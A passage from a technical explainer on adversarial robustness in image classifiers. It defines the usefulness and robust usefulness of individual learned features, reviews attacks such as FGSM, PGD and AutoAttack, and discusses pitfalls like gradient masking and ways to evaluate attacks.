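# Measuring how useful and how robust individual learned features are in trained neural networks

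## What a learned feature is and what it means for one to be useful or robust

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". The network computes these scores in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. Training adjusts the computation until the right class usually gets the highest score. The numbers computed between the pixels and the scores are the values of the network's learned features. A feature is a function from an input to a real number that a trained network computes. One feature might take high values on pictures with fur, but many features have no obvious description.

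Researchers score a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts the label on ordinary pictures. They also measure its robust usefulness, which is how well it still predicts the label after each picture is changed slightly in whatever way weakens that prediction most. This second score comes from research on adversarial examples.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. One network in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) sorts CIFAR-10 pictures into cats and aeroplanes. An attack alters the pixel values of a cat picture so that the network labels it "aeroplane". Such changes are typically too small for a person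 to notice.

The perturbation budget, or ε (epsilon), is the largest change the adversary may make, measured in a stated norm. A claim about robustness means little without both the budget and the norm. The most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, limits the change to each pixel value separately. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each pixel value move by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the adversary can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

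Random changes of the same size do far less harm. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* also shows the same cat picture under two large random perturbations of equal Euclidean length, one of which leaves the network's answer correct. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute the difference to the way many small changes add up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. Moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so at a budget of 8/255 the shift is about 96m. Changing one pixel value from black to full brightness shifts the sum by only about m. Random noise has less effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum mostly cancel.

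That reasoning led to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the network's loss, the penalty that training minimises, with respect to each pixel value. It then moves every pixel value by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 (a different pixel scale, so not comparable with 8/255), this single step raised one network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

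Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This was somewhat optimistic as a guide to testing. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to a loss whose gradient can vanish when the network is very confident, which is a form of gradient masking.

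Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, a third (FAB) also uses gradients, and the fourth (Square Attack) only queries the network's outputs. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy (the share of test pictures still classified correctly under attack) was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

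At each step of adversarial training, an attack searches for the perturbations within the budget that raise the loss most, and the update then lowers the loss on the perturbed pictures. Training minimises the expected value of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where θ denotes the network's parameters and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. Mądry and colleagues used a network that reaches 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after standard training, which uses only unmodified examples. After adversarial training at 8/255, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

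The public leaderboard RobustBench shows how much robust accuracy has improved. It lists a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The Mądry model scores 87.14% and 44.04%, and the top model, a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, scores 93.68% and 73.71%. The test has hardly changed. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses the same dataset, budget and attacks, and reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a small network trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training.

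### The penultimate layer and the units that researchers score

These figures all describe a network's final answer, but its features are found a step earlier. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses an example in which the last convolutional layer has 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions. Averaging each channel over its 196 positions would leave 512 numbers.

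In many common designs those averages are the penultimate layer: the last hidden layer, whose outputs go straight into a linear classifier. The linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and so obtains a class score. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is just the sign of

b + Σ w_f · f(x),

where f runs over the penultimate features, w_f is the weight on feature f, and b is the constant. The layer is a natural place to measure because everything after it is a weighted vote. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, observe that the vast majority of work takes "features" to mean neuron activations, most often those of this layer. But the definition of a feature covers any number that a network computes, and researchers have scored several kinds of unit:

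- A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is the feature's value.
- A channel is one feature map of a convolutional layer, which researchers usually average over positions to get one number. Some papers, including that of Li and colleagues, use "neuron" for this.
- A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations. There are infinitely many, so whoever scores directions must first choose a set of them.
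- A dictionary feature is a direction that comes from a sparse decomposition of the activations, a method that rebuilds each activation vector from a few entries of a long learned list. A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool.
- A subnetwork is what remains after deleting most of a network's connections or units. It produces class scores of its own, so one can test it as a small classifier.

A feature in this sense is something the network computes from an image. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, use a separate word, pattern, for what the image itself contains. For example, the set of all images that contain a stop sign is a pattern, and a neuron that responds to those images computes a feature.

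### Definitions of usefulness and robust usefulness

The standard definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They take a two-class problem with labels y = +1 or −1 and rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance one, so that multiplying a feature by a constant cannot change its score. A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

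E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. The left-hand side is the feature's usefulness. It cannot exceed 1, and it is positive when the feature tends to share the label's sign. If it comes out negative, −f is the useful feature.

For robust usefulness, the adversary perturbs each input before anyone reads off the feature. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

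E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

The minimum is inside the average, so each picture gets its own worst perturbation. This is the worst perturbation for the one feature being measured, and it may not be the one that best fools the whole network. A feature is non-robust if it is useful on clean inputs but its robust usefulness is zero or negative, though Ilyas and colleagues strictly require a negative value. Negative values are possible because an adversary with enough budget can reverse the feature's correlation with the label, not just erase it.

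The label "non-robust" depends on the budget, and linear features show how. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the case of a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values with weight vector a. Its robust usefulness is

E[y · f(x)] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ.

Here ‖a‖\* is the most that one unit of budget can shift the weighted sum (for an ℓ∞ budget, the sum of the absolute weights), and ‖a‖_Σ is the spread of the weighted sum across the data. Robust usefulness falls linearly as the budget grows. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.5, and its robust usefulness falls by 0.1 for each 1/255 of budget. The feature counts as robust at 4/255, where its robust usefulness is 0.1, but as non-robust at 8/255, where it is −0.3. Its critical radius, the smallest budget at which robust usefulness reaches zero, is 5/255. For features deeper in a network, the decline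 may not be linear, but a larger budget never raises robust usefulness.

Goh also found a weakness in the definition. The main axes of variation in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs seemed to include no useful non-robust features, but Goh could construct such features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile features that each predict the label only weakly, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust because its robust part correlates with the label and an adversary can reverse the mixture's correlation by changing its fragile part, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that the definition admits such mixtures but argued that their experiments rule them out as the explanation of their results. The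 problem remains open for anyone scoring single neurons, because a neuron may well be such a mixture.

Tsilivis and Kempe replace correlation with accuracy, using the feature alone as a classifier. Its usefulness is the share of inputs on which the sign of the feature matches the label, and its robustness is the share on which the sign still matches under the worst allowed perturbation. A feature counts as useful if it is more accurate than always guessing the most common label. These scores extend easily to many classes, because a prediction is either right or wrong however many classes there are.

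It also changes which features count as robust. Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature non-robust only if its accuracy under attack is zero or nearly zero. A feature that takes only the values +1 and −1 and is right on 90% of clean inputs and 20% of attacked ones is therefore robust by their definition. It is non-robust by the 2019 definition, because its correlation with the label under attack is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Counts of "robust features" from papers that use different definitions are therefore not comparable.

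### Why results for whole networks do not settle the matter

Ilyas and colleagues used these definitions to argue where adversarial examples come from. Standard training favors any feature that predicts the label, and a loss on unmodified pictures does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones. They argue that standard networks therefore come to rely on useful non-robust features, which do predict the labels of new pictures, and that an adversary fools the network by changing these features to indicate the wrong label. As evidence, they trained new networks on altered training sets and measured their accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

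The accuracy of a whole network is only loose evidence about this claim. The standard network's accuracy falls to 0.0% under AutoAttack. In a two-class problem with equally common classes, suppose that every feature kept a positive robust usefulness and that the final layer gave each one a weight with the same sign as its correlation with the label. The weighted sum would then still favour the right class on average, so no attack could succeed on every picture. An accuracy of zero therefore implies that at least one feature in the penultimate layer fails to stay useful under attack, or that some weights have the opposite sign to their features' correlations. With ten classes, this argument holds only roughly. The zero accuracy also doesn't show whether nine-tenths of the features fail or only a handful with large weights.

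High robust accuracy is also a poor guide to individual features, because a model can be robust even when none of its features is. Suppose each input has four coordinates, all equal to the label, and each coordinate is a feature. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can change any one feature from 1 times the label to −0.5 times the label, so every feature has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of −0.5. Yet a classifier that adds up the four features never errs under the same attack, because the adversary has to spread its budget over all four and can only reduce their total agreement with the label from 4 to 1. Ilyas and colleagues are careful to describe adversarial training as preventing a useful but non-robust *combination* of features. Springer and colleagues are less careful when they call the penultimate features of an adversarially trained network robust "by definition", since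 each feature could fail the test their definition sets.

The drop in accuracy from adversarial training is just as ambiguous. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models averaged 7.9 percentage points lower accuracy on clean images than standard ones. This average covers the 41 models at a perturbation limit of 8/255 whose exact architecture has a known accuracy under standard training. These networks may have lost useful but fragile features, or they may compute much the same features and weight them differently.

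Experiments on training sets have another limit. If a new network learns to classify from data in which only fragile patterns match the labels, this shows that such patterns exist and that networks can learn them, but it doesn't measure how strongly any given neuron of the original network responds to them. Tsilivis and Kempe complained in 2022 that, outside simple linear models, earlier work had shown such features only indirectly or had assumed that they exist.

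Two questions therefore require scores for individual features. The first is whether standard and adversarially trained networks differ in their individual features or mainly in how the final layer weights similar features. The second is whether the scores within a network form two groups, one robust and one non-robust, or a continuum. A count of non-robust features cannot answer the second question, because any fixed budget will divide even a continuous range of critical radii into two groups. Evidence for two kinds of feature would have to be a gap in the scores that does not depend on the choice of budget.

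## How to score one feature and how the score can mislead

With two classes, the definitions of usefulness and robust usefulness turn into a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose the unit, for example one channel averaged over its positions. This fixes the function f.
2. Standardise it. Run held-out pictures (ones outside the training set) through the network, compute the mean and standard deviation of f, and from then on subtract that mean and divide by that standard deviation. Both numbers stay fixed during the attack.
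3. Average y · f(x) over clean pictures to get the usefulness. If it is negative, use −f instead.
4. For each picture, search within the budget for the perturbation that makes y · f(x + δ) as low as possible. PGD can do this with the feature in place of the loss: it pushes f down when y = +1 and up when y = −1. Keep the lowest value from any step of any restart.
5. Average those lowest values. The result estimates the feature's robust usefulness.

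The fourth step needs no new tools. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) uses PGD to increase one chosen component of a network's representation, though it does so to visualize what the component responds to. The fourth step takes more computation than an ordinary robustness test because every feature needs its own attack. For 512 features, 10,000 test pictures and 20 steps, PGD computes about 102 million gradients, compared with 200,000 for a single attack on the network's answer. Using fewer pictures takes less time but makes the averages noisier.

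### Linear features and the critical radius

Goh's formula for a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values takes only a few lines to derive. Let g be the standardised weights, meaning the raw weights divided by the feature's standard deviation. Then

y · f(x + δ) = y · f(x) + y · (g · δ).

The adversary controls only the last term. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value g · δ can take within a budget ε is ε‖g‖\*. Since −δ is allowed whenever δ is, the smallest value is −ε‖g‖\*. The label therefore makes no difference, and every picture loses the same amount. Averaging over pictures gives

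robust usefulness = ρ − ε‖g‖\*,

where ρ is the usefulness. For an ℓ2 budget the dual norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of g. The derivation ignores the fact that pixel values have to stay between black and full brightness. That limit can only hinder the adversary, so the true figure may be slightly higher.

For a linear feature g is also the gradient, so ‖g‖\* is the standardised gradient norm, and the critical radius is ρ/‖g‖\*. Take two features that are equally useful, with ρ = 0.6, but have gradient norms of 0.2 (feature A) and 5 (feature B):

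| | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.1 | at ε = 0.5 | at ε = 4 | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A (norm 0.2) | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 3.0 |
| Feature B (norm 5) | 0.1 | −1.9 | −19.4 | 0.12 |

At a budget of 0.5, A is robust and B is not. B's score of −1.9 is below −1, the minimum for a correlation, because the scale was fixed on clean pictures and the attack moves B by 2.5 of its clean standard deviations.

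Goh scored features of truck and frog pictures under an ℓ2 adversary. The features were the singular vectors of the data, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. For a direction of length one, the standard deviation is the singular value λ, so the standardised gradient norm is 1/λ and the critical radius is ρλ. A feature is therefore fragile when the pictures hardly vary along it. High-frequency directions, which correspond to fine detail, were both less useful and less robust. This is some evidence for a continuum, though only for one pair of classes and one choice of directions.

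Features deeper in a network are not linear, so their gradients vary between images and along the path of the attack. Subtracting ε times the average gradient norm is then only an approximation for small budgets. For larger ones, the researcher has to run the attack at several budgets to find where the score crosses zero. A bisection search works because true robust usefulness never rises with the budget. If the score is 0.2 at 2/255 and −0.1 at 4/255, the next budget to try is 3/255.

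Measuring robustness at a single budget can also mislead when comparing whole networks. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting robust accuracy as a curve over all budgets, because the curves of different models can cross. Moving the budget away from RobustBench's usual value shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

### Scores that depend on scale and on the choice of axes

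Standardisation matters because a network can compute exactly the same class scores with its neurons on different scales. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then keeps every class score the same. If the raw average of y · f was 0.3 and the raw gradient norm was 2, they become 3 and 20, so a ranking by raw gradient norm would make the neuron look ten times more fragile. Standardisation cancels the change because the standard deviation also grows tenfold.

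*One Neuron to Fool Them All* (2020) uses a different kind of raw score. It computes how far each penultimate neuron's activation would have to move to make the correct class tie with another class. This distance is the gap between the two class scores divided by the difference between the neuron's two outgoing weights. With a gap of 6 and a weight difference of 2, the activation has to move by 3. After the rescaling above, the weight difference is 0.2 and the activation has to move by 30. The paper plots scaled values of this score when it compares differently trained networks. Even a scaled value measures only how far the activation must move, not how large a change to the picture would move it that far.

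A neuron that never activates has no standardised score, because its standard deviation is zero. If a neuron activates on only a handful of pictures, its score depends heavily on those pictures.

A change of axes is harder to deal with. The final classifier takes weighted sums of the penultimate layer, so rotating the layer's axes and adjusting the classifier's weights to match leaves every class score unchanged. Suppose features A and B from the table are uncorrelated and have perpendicular gradients, and the budget is in the ℓ2 norm. Rotating by 45 degrees replaces them with C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2. C has a usefulness of 0.85 and a gradient norm of 3.54, so at a budget of 0.5 its robust usefulness is −0.92. D has a usefulness of zero. The rotation has replaced one robust and one non-robust feature with one non-robust and one useless feature, even though the classifier's scores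 are the same for every input.

The definition of robust usefulness doesn't single out any axes, so a statement such as "30% of the features are robust" describes a network together with a choice of axes. Goh's mixture of a robust feature and a useless fragile one raises the same difficulty, because the choice of axes determines whether the researcher sees the mixture or its parts. One can still reasonably argue for using neurons as the units, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and so singles out those axes inside the network.

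### Zero gradients and gradient masking

An inactive ReLU neuron can look perfectly robust when it is not. Suppose the neuron's weighted sum is −0.1 on a picture with the label −1, so its output is zero. The adversary wants to switch the neuron on. If one unit of budget can raise the weighted sum by 5, a budget of 0.5 can raise it to 2.4. But the output is flat around the clean picture, so its gradient is zero and PGD never takes a step. Random restarts may not help, since random changes usually shift a weighted sum far less than targeted ones do. On a picture with the label +1, an inactive neuron is already at its lowest value, so the adversary can do no more damage.

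For a single neuron, a simple remedy is to attack the weighted sum before the ReLU, because the perturbation that raises that sum the most also raises the output the most. A channel averaged over 196 positions needs more care, because the gradient comes only from the active positions and the inactive ones have no effect on PGD's steps.

This is a small case of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design masks gradients and found three causes. Some operations have no gradient or a wrong one, because they are not differentiable or because of numerical error. Randomness in the network makes a single gradient unreliable. Very deep computations can make gradients vanish or explode. Seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on one of these effects, and new attacks broke six of them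 completely and one partially. For non-differentiable operations, Athalye and colleagues ran the forward pass normally and used a smooth approximation only to compute gradients. The same method would let some gradient through the inactive positions of a channel.

Other activation rules cause worse problems. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can alter which values survive, so the gradient poorly predicts how the network responds to a slightly different picture. Some sparse autoencoders use the same top-k rule, so gradient-based scores of their dictionary features need the same caution.

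Gradient masking can also appear in networks not designed to resist attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports classifiers, trained on voting datasets, that were so confident that floating-point arithmetic rounded their gradients to zero. A modified loss solved the problem. An attack on a penultimate feature avoids this particular failure because it doesn't convert class scores into probabilities.

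### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Any attack returns the value of y · f at some allowed perturbation, and that value cannot be lower than the true minimum. The average over pictures is therefore an upper bound on robust usefulness. If the average is −0.1, the feature is non-robust at that budget on those pictures, since a better attack could only lower the score. An average of +0.1 is inconclusive, because a better attack might still push it below zero. For the same reason, a critical radius found by attack is an upper bound on the true one.

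Weak attacks can only make features look more robust than they are. If an attack works on most neurons but stalls on some, the stalled neurons will have high scores and form a cluster that could be mistaken for a second, robust kind of feature.

A certificate is a proof that limits the possible damage, so it gives a lower bound on robust usefulness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. If f provably changes by at most L per unit of budget, robust usefulness at budget ε is at least ρ − εL. With ρ = 0.6 and L = 2, the lower bound at a budget of 0.2 is 0.2. If an attack gives 0.45 there, robust usefulness is between 0.2 and 0.45, and the feature is certainly robust. At a budget of 0.5, the lower bound drops to −0.4. If the attack gives 0.25, the two bounds don't settle whether the feature is robust.

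For linear features, the two bounds are equal. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) derives exact certificates for linear classifiers on top of a linear projection of the input, but for non-linear classifiers it gives only bounds of the form ρ − εL. For a deep network, the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across layers, gives a valid L, but this product is usually far too large to be informative. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that a proof covers only the specific images it was computed for.

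Sampling gradients near each picture and taking the largest gives only an estimate of L, not a guaranteed bound. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explains this problem for CLEVER, a score that estimates a lower limit on the perturbation needed to fool a network. Gradient masking makes the estimate too high. With an inactive ReLU neuron, for example, every sampled gradient could be zero, and the estimated critical radius would be infinite.

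### Checks on the attack

Since exact minima are out of reach for most features, a score is only as good as the attack behind it. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a failing attack, and Carlini and colleagues expand them into a long checklist. Both were written for whole networks, but most of the advice carries over to a single feature:

- Many small steps should lower the score at least as much as one large step.
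- A larger budget should never give a higher score.
- Random perturbations should not beat the gradient attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 per picture.
- An attack that uses no gradients should beat the gradient attack on very few pictures. If it often wins, the gradients are probably masked.
- Doubling the number of steps should barely change the result.
- When several attacks are available, take the lowest value for each picture and then average. Averaging each attack separately and choosing the lowest average gives a weaker result.

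Athalye and colleagues also expect an attack with an unlimited budget to reduce any classifier's accuracy to zero. The equivalent test for a feature uses an ℓ∞ budget of 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, which lets the adversary turn any picture into any other. For pictures labelled +1, the attack should then push the feature at least as low as its lowest value in the test set, and it is failing if it doesn't.

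Passing these checks does not prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their list neither necessary nor sufficient. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against the common practice of treating the five warning signs as conclusive, since they miss some cases of masking. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, even though almost all of the original papers had tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all nine defences they tested in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022).

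Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) offer a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that suits feature scores unusually well. They freeze the network up to the penultimate layer. Around one clean picture, they sample some perturbed copies well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge. They then train a new linear readout on the penultimate features to separate the two groups perfectly. The points at the edge are then adversarial examples by construction, so a competent attack on the new readout must find one. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attacks used in the original evaluation failed this test.

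The new readout is a weighted sum of penultimate-layer features, so it is a direction in that layer, and its weakness is known. A researcher who scores directions can plant such readouts and measure how often the attack finds the weakness. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a purely random attack on each readout to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

More recent work measures how far an attack falls short of the best available result. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how closely it matched the best result from all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, one version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Such details could easily explain a difference between two papers' feature scores too.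 Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack does not measure how far it falls short. They build ensembles from a large pool of attacks and measure how close each ensemble comes to the best result from the whole pool. A similar check for a single feature is to add attacks one at a time and report how much each one lowers the score.

A smooth, settled loss curve during an attack reveals little about how robust the target is, so it can't replace measuring robustness directly. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD attacks step by step on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves, and their gradients were about equally steady from step to step.

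### Attacking the feature or attacking the network

Attacking the network once and recording what happens to every feature would take much less computation than attacking each feature separately. But the single attack may miss a given feature's worst perturbation, so the resulting score is either equal to the true score or too high.

The error can be large. Suppose two features have perpendicular gradients of length 1, and the final layer gives them weights of 0.1 and 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, the best attack on the weighted sum uses almost all of the budget on the heavily weighted feature and lowers the other by only about 0.1. If the lightly weighted feature has a usefulness of 0.6, it appears to keep 0.5 under attack, but an attack aimed at that feature would leave it at −0.4. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every pixel by the full budget, so the problem is smaller, but it still occurs when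 two features need opposite changes to the same pixels.

The score that takes less compute, which records features under an attack on the whole network, also depends on the final layer's weights. Two networks with identical features but different final layers would get different scores, so we couldn't use the score to tell whether adversarial training changes the features or only their weights. Tramèr and colleagues describe the general mistake of choosing an attack loss that is a poor proxy for the real goal, in which case even a perfect optimiser can fail. Recording features under an attack on the network is still a sensible way to learn how they behave when someone fools the network, but it doesn't measure robust usefulness.

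Nor can one add up correctly measured feature scores to get the robustness of the model. Write hᵢ(x) for feature i multiplied by its weight in the final layer. For any allowed perturbation δ and every i,

y · hᵢ(x + δ) ≥ min over δ′ of y · hᵢ(x + δ′),

because a minimum cannot exceed any of the values it ranges over. Adding these inequalities over all the features gives

Σ y · hᵢ(x + δ) ≥ Σ min over δ′ of y · hᵢ(x + δ′).

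This holds for every δ, including the one that makes the left-hand side smallest. So for each picture, and therefore on average, the sum of the separate worst cases is at most the worst case of the sum. The two are equal only when a single perturbation is the worst one for every feature.

The earlier example with four coordinates had such a gap, and the gap can be much larger in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 512 features, each with a usefulness of 0.04, a weight of 1, and a gradient of length 1 perpendicular to all the others. Each feature has a critical radius of 0.04, so at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 each has a robust usefulness of −0.46. Their sum has a usefulness of about 20.5 and a gradient of length √512, or about 22.6, so its critical radius is about 0.9, more than twenty times that of any single feature.

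When classes are equally common, a positive total of the weighted worst cases guarantees that the network's score favours the right class on average under attack, even if some single features fail. We can't conclude anything about the network from a negative total.

### More than two classes, and choosing features by their scores

The definitions so far assume two classes. The usual extension to more classes is to score each feature once per class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), for example, calls a feature useful for class c if it correlates with the label being c. In CIFAR-10, scoring a feature for the cat class means setting y = +1 on cats and −1 on the other nine classes.

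The labels are now unbalanced, which changes the scale. If one picture in ten is a cat, a feature that always outputs −1 would score 0.8 for "cat" unless its mean were subtracted. Even after standardisation, usefulness cannot exceed the standard deviation of the label, which is 0.6. Giving cats half of the total weight, in both the standardisation and the averages, restores the maximum of 1. Without this reweighting, pictures without cats, on which the feature should be low, carry nine-tenths of the weight in the robust score. A ReLU neuron that detects cats is likely to be inactive on those pictures, so the zero-gradient problem affects most of the data.

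Scoring one class at a time also undervalues features that separate groups of classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and a feature that perfectly separated the two groups would have an unweighted usefulness of only 0.16 for "cat". Accuracy-based scores like those of Tsilivis and Kempe avoid the lopsided labels, but they need a rule for choosing one of the ten classes from the feature's value, and the result depends on that rule.

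Every extra choice also creates a chance to select noise. Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 useless features on 100 pictures. Each measured usefulness varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the best feature will probably score above 0.3 by luck. Its expected usefulness on new pictures is still zero. With 10,000 pictures, the best would score only about 0.03, but attacking every feature takes a lot of computation, which encourages small samples. Picking each feature's sign or best class on the scoring data inflates scores in the same way, and masks fitted to each picture using its true label carry a similar risk.

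Researchers can reduce selection effects by standardising the features and choosing their signs, classes and a shortlist on one set of held-out pictures, then computing the scores on another. This does not remove every selection effect, however. A researcher who keeps the features with the highest robust usefulness will tend to keep those on which the attack failed. If it failed because of a masked gradient, it will fail on the new pictures too, so the shortlisted features most need a second, different attack.

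## Sensitivity of single neurons and channels in standard and adversarially trained models

Researchers who compare single units between networks have mostly used scores that don't depend on the label. Some measure how much perturbing the image changes a unit's activation, and others measure how much the prediction depends on that activation. Together, these measurements help show whether adversarial training changes the features or only reweights them. Attacks should change the activations of single units less if the features have changed, and as much as before if they have only been reweighted.

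### How far an attack can move a unit

The most direct comparison comes from Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They attacked the penultimate units of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photographs, one unit at a time. Their score for unit i is

E[ max over allowed δ of |hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)| ] / σᵢ,

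where hᵢ(x) is the unit's activation and σᵢ is its standard deviation over clean pictures. Each maximum is the best result of 100 PGD runs from random starting points. Under small ℓ2 perturbations, the standard network's units moved by more than ten standard deviations on average. The units of two adversarially trained networks moved far less. For comparison, Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Those sites moved about a tenth as much as the standard network's units, and the adversarially trained units moved slightly less than the sites did. The monkey figure is a lower bound, because the attacks on the brain relied on an approximate model of it.

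This score is computed without the final layer, so the difference between the standard and adversarially trained networks is in their features. Adversarial training changed the features these networks compute, not just how the final layer weights them.

The score is close to robust usefulness, because the attack targets the unit itself and dividing by σᵢ cancels any rescaling. The only difference is that the score does not use the label. As with a certificate, a limit of s on the average shift keeps robust usefulness at or above ρ − s. A shift of ten standard deviations is too large for this bound to guarantee anything, and it probably makes the typical unit in a standard model non-robust. These activations can't go below zero, so such a large shift is almost always upward, and an upward shift is harmful on every picture outside the classes the unit favours. But Guo and colleagues summarise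 the artificial units by their mean and standard deviation, which cannot show whether the units form two groups.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, had already used a score that takes less computation. They attack the network's answer once per picture, which gives a perturbed picture x′, and record how far each channel moves:

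neuron sensitivity = average over pictures of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / dim F(x).

Here F(x) is the channel's grid of activations, ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and dim F(x) is the number of positions, so the score is the mean absolute change per position. A low score does not show that the channel is robust, because the attack targets the network and not the channel.

Zhang and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained versions of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. Channels were less sensitive after adversarial training in every layer the researchers plotted. Within each layer, a small share of channels were much more sensitive than the rest. Zhang and colleagues call the most sensitive 10% "sensitive neurons", but they chose that cut-off, so it doesn't mark a gap between two groups.

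Raw changes are not comparable between layers or networks, because activations have different scales. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a sensitivity ratio, the average of ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₁ / ‖F(x)‖₁. A ratio of 1 means that the change is as large as the activation itself. These are the averages for the last four convolutional layers:

| Layer | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1/255 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8/255 |
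|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

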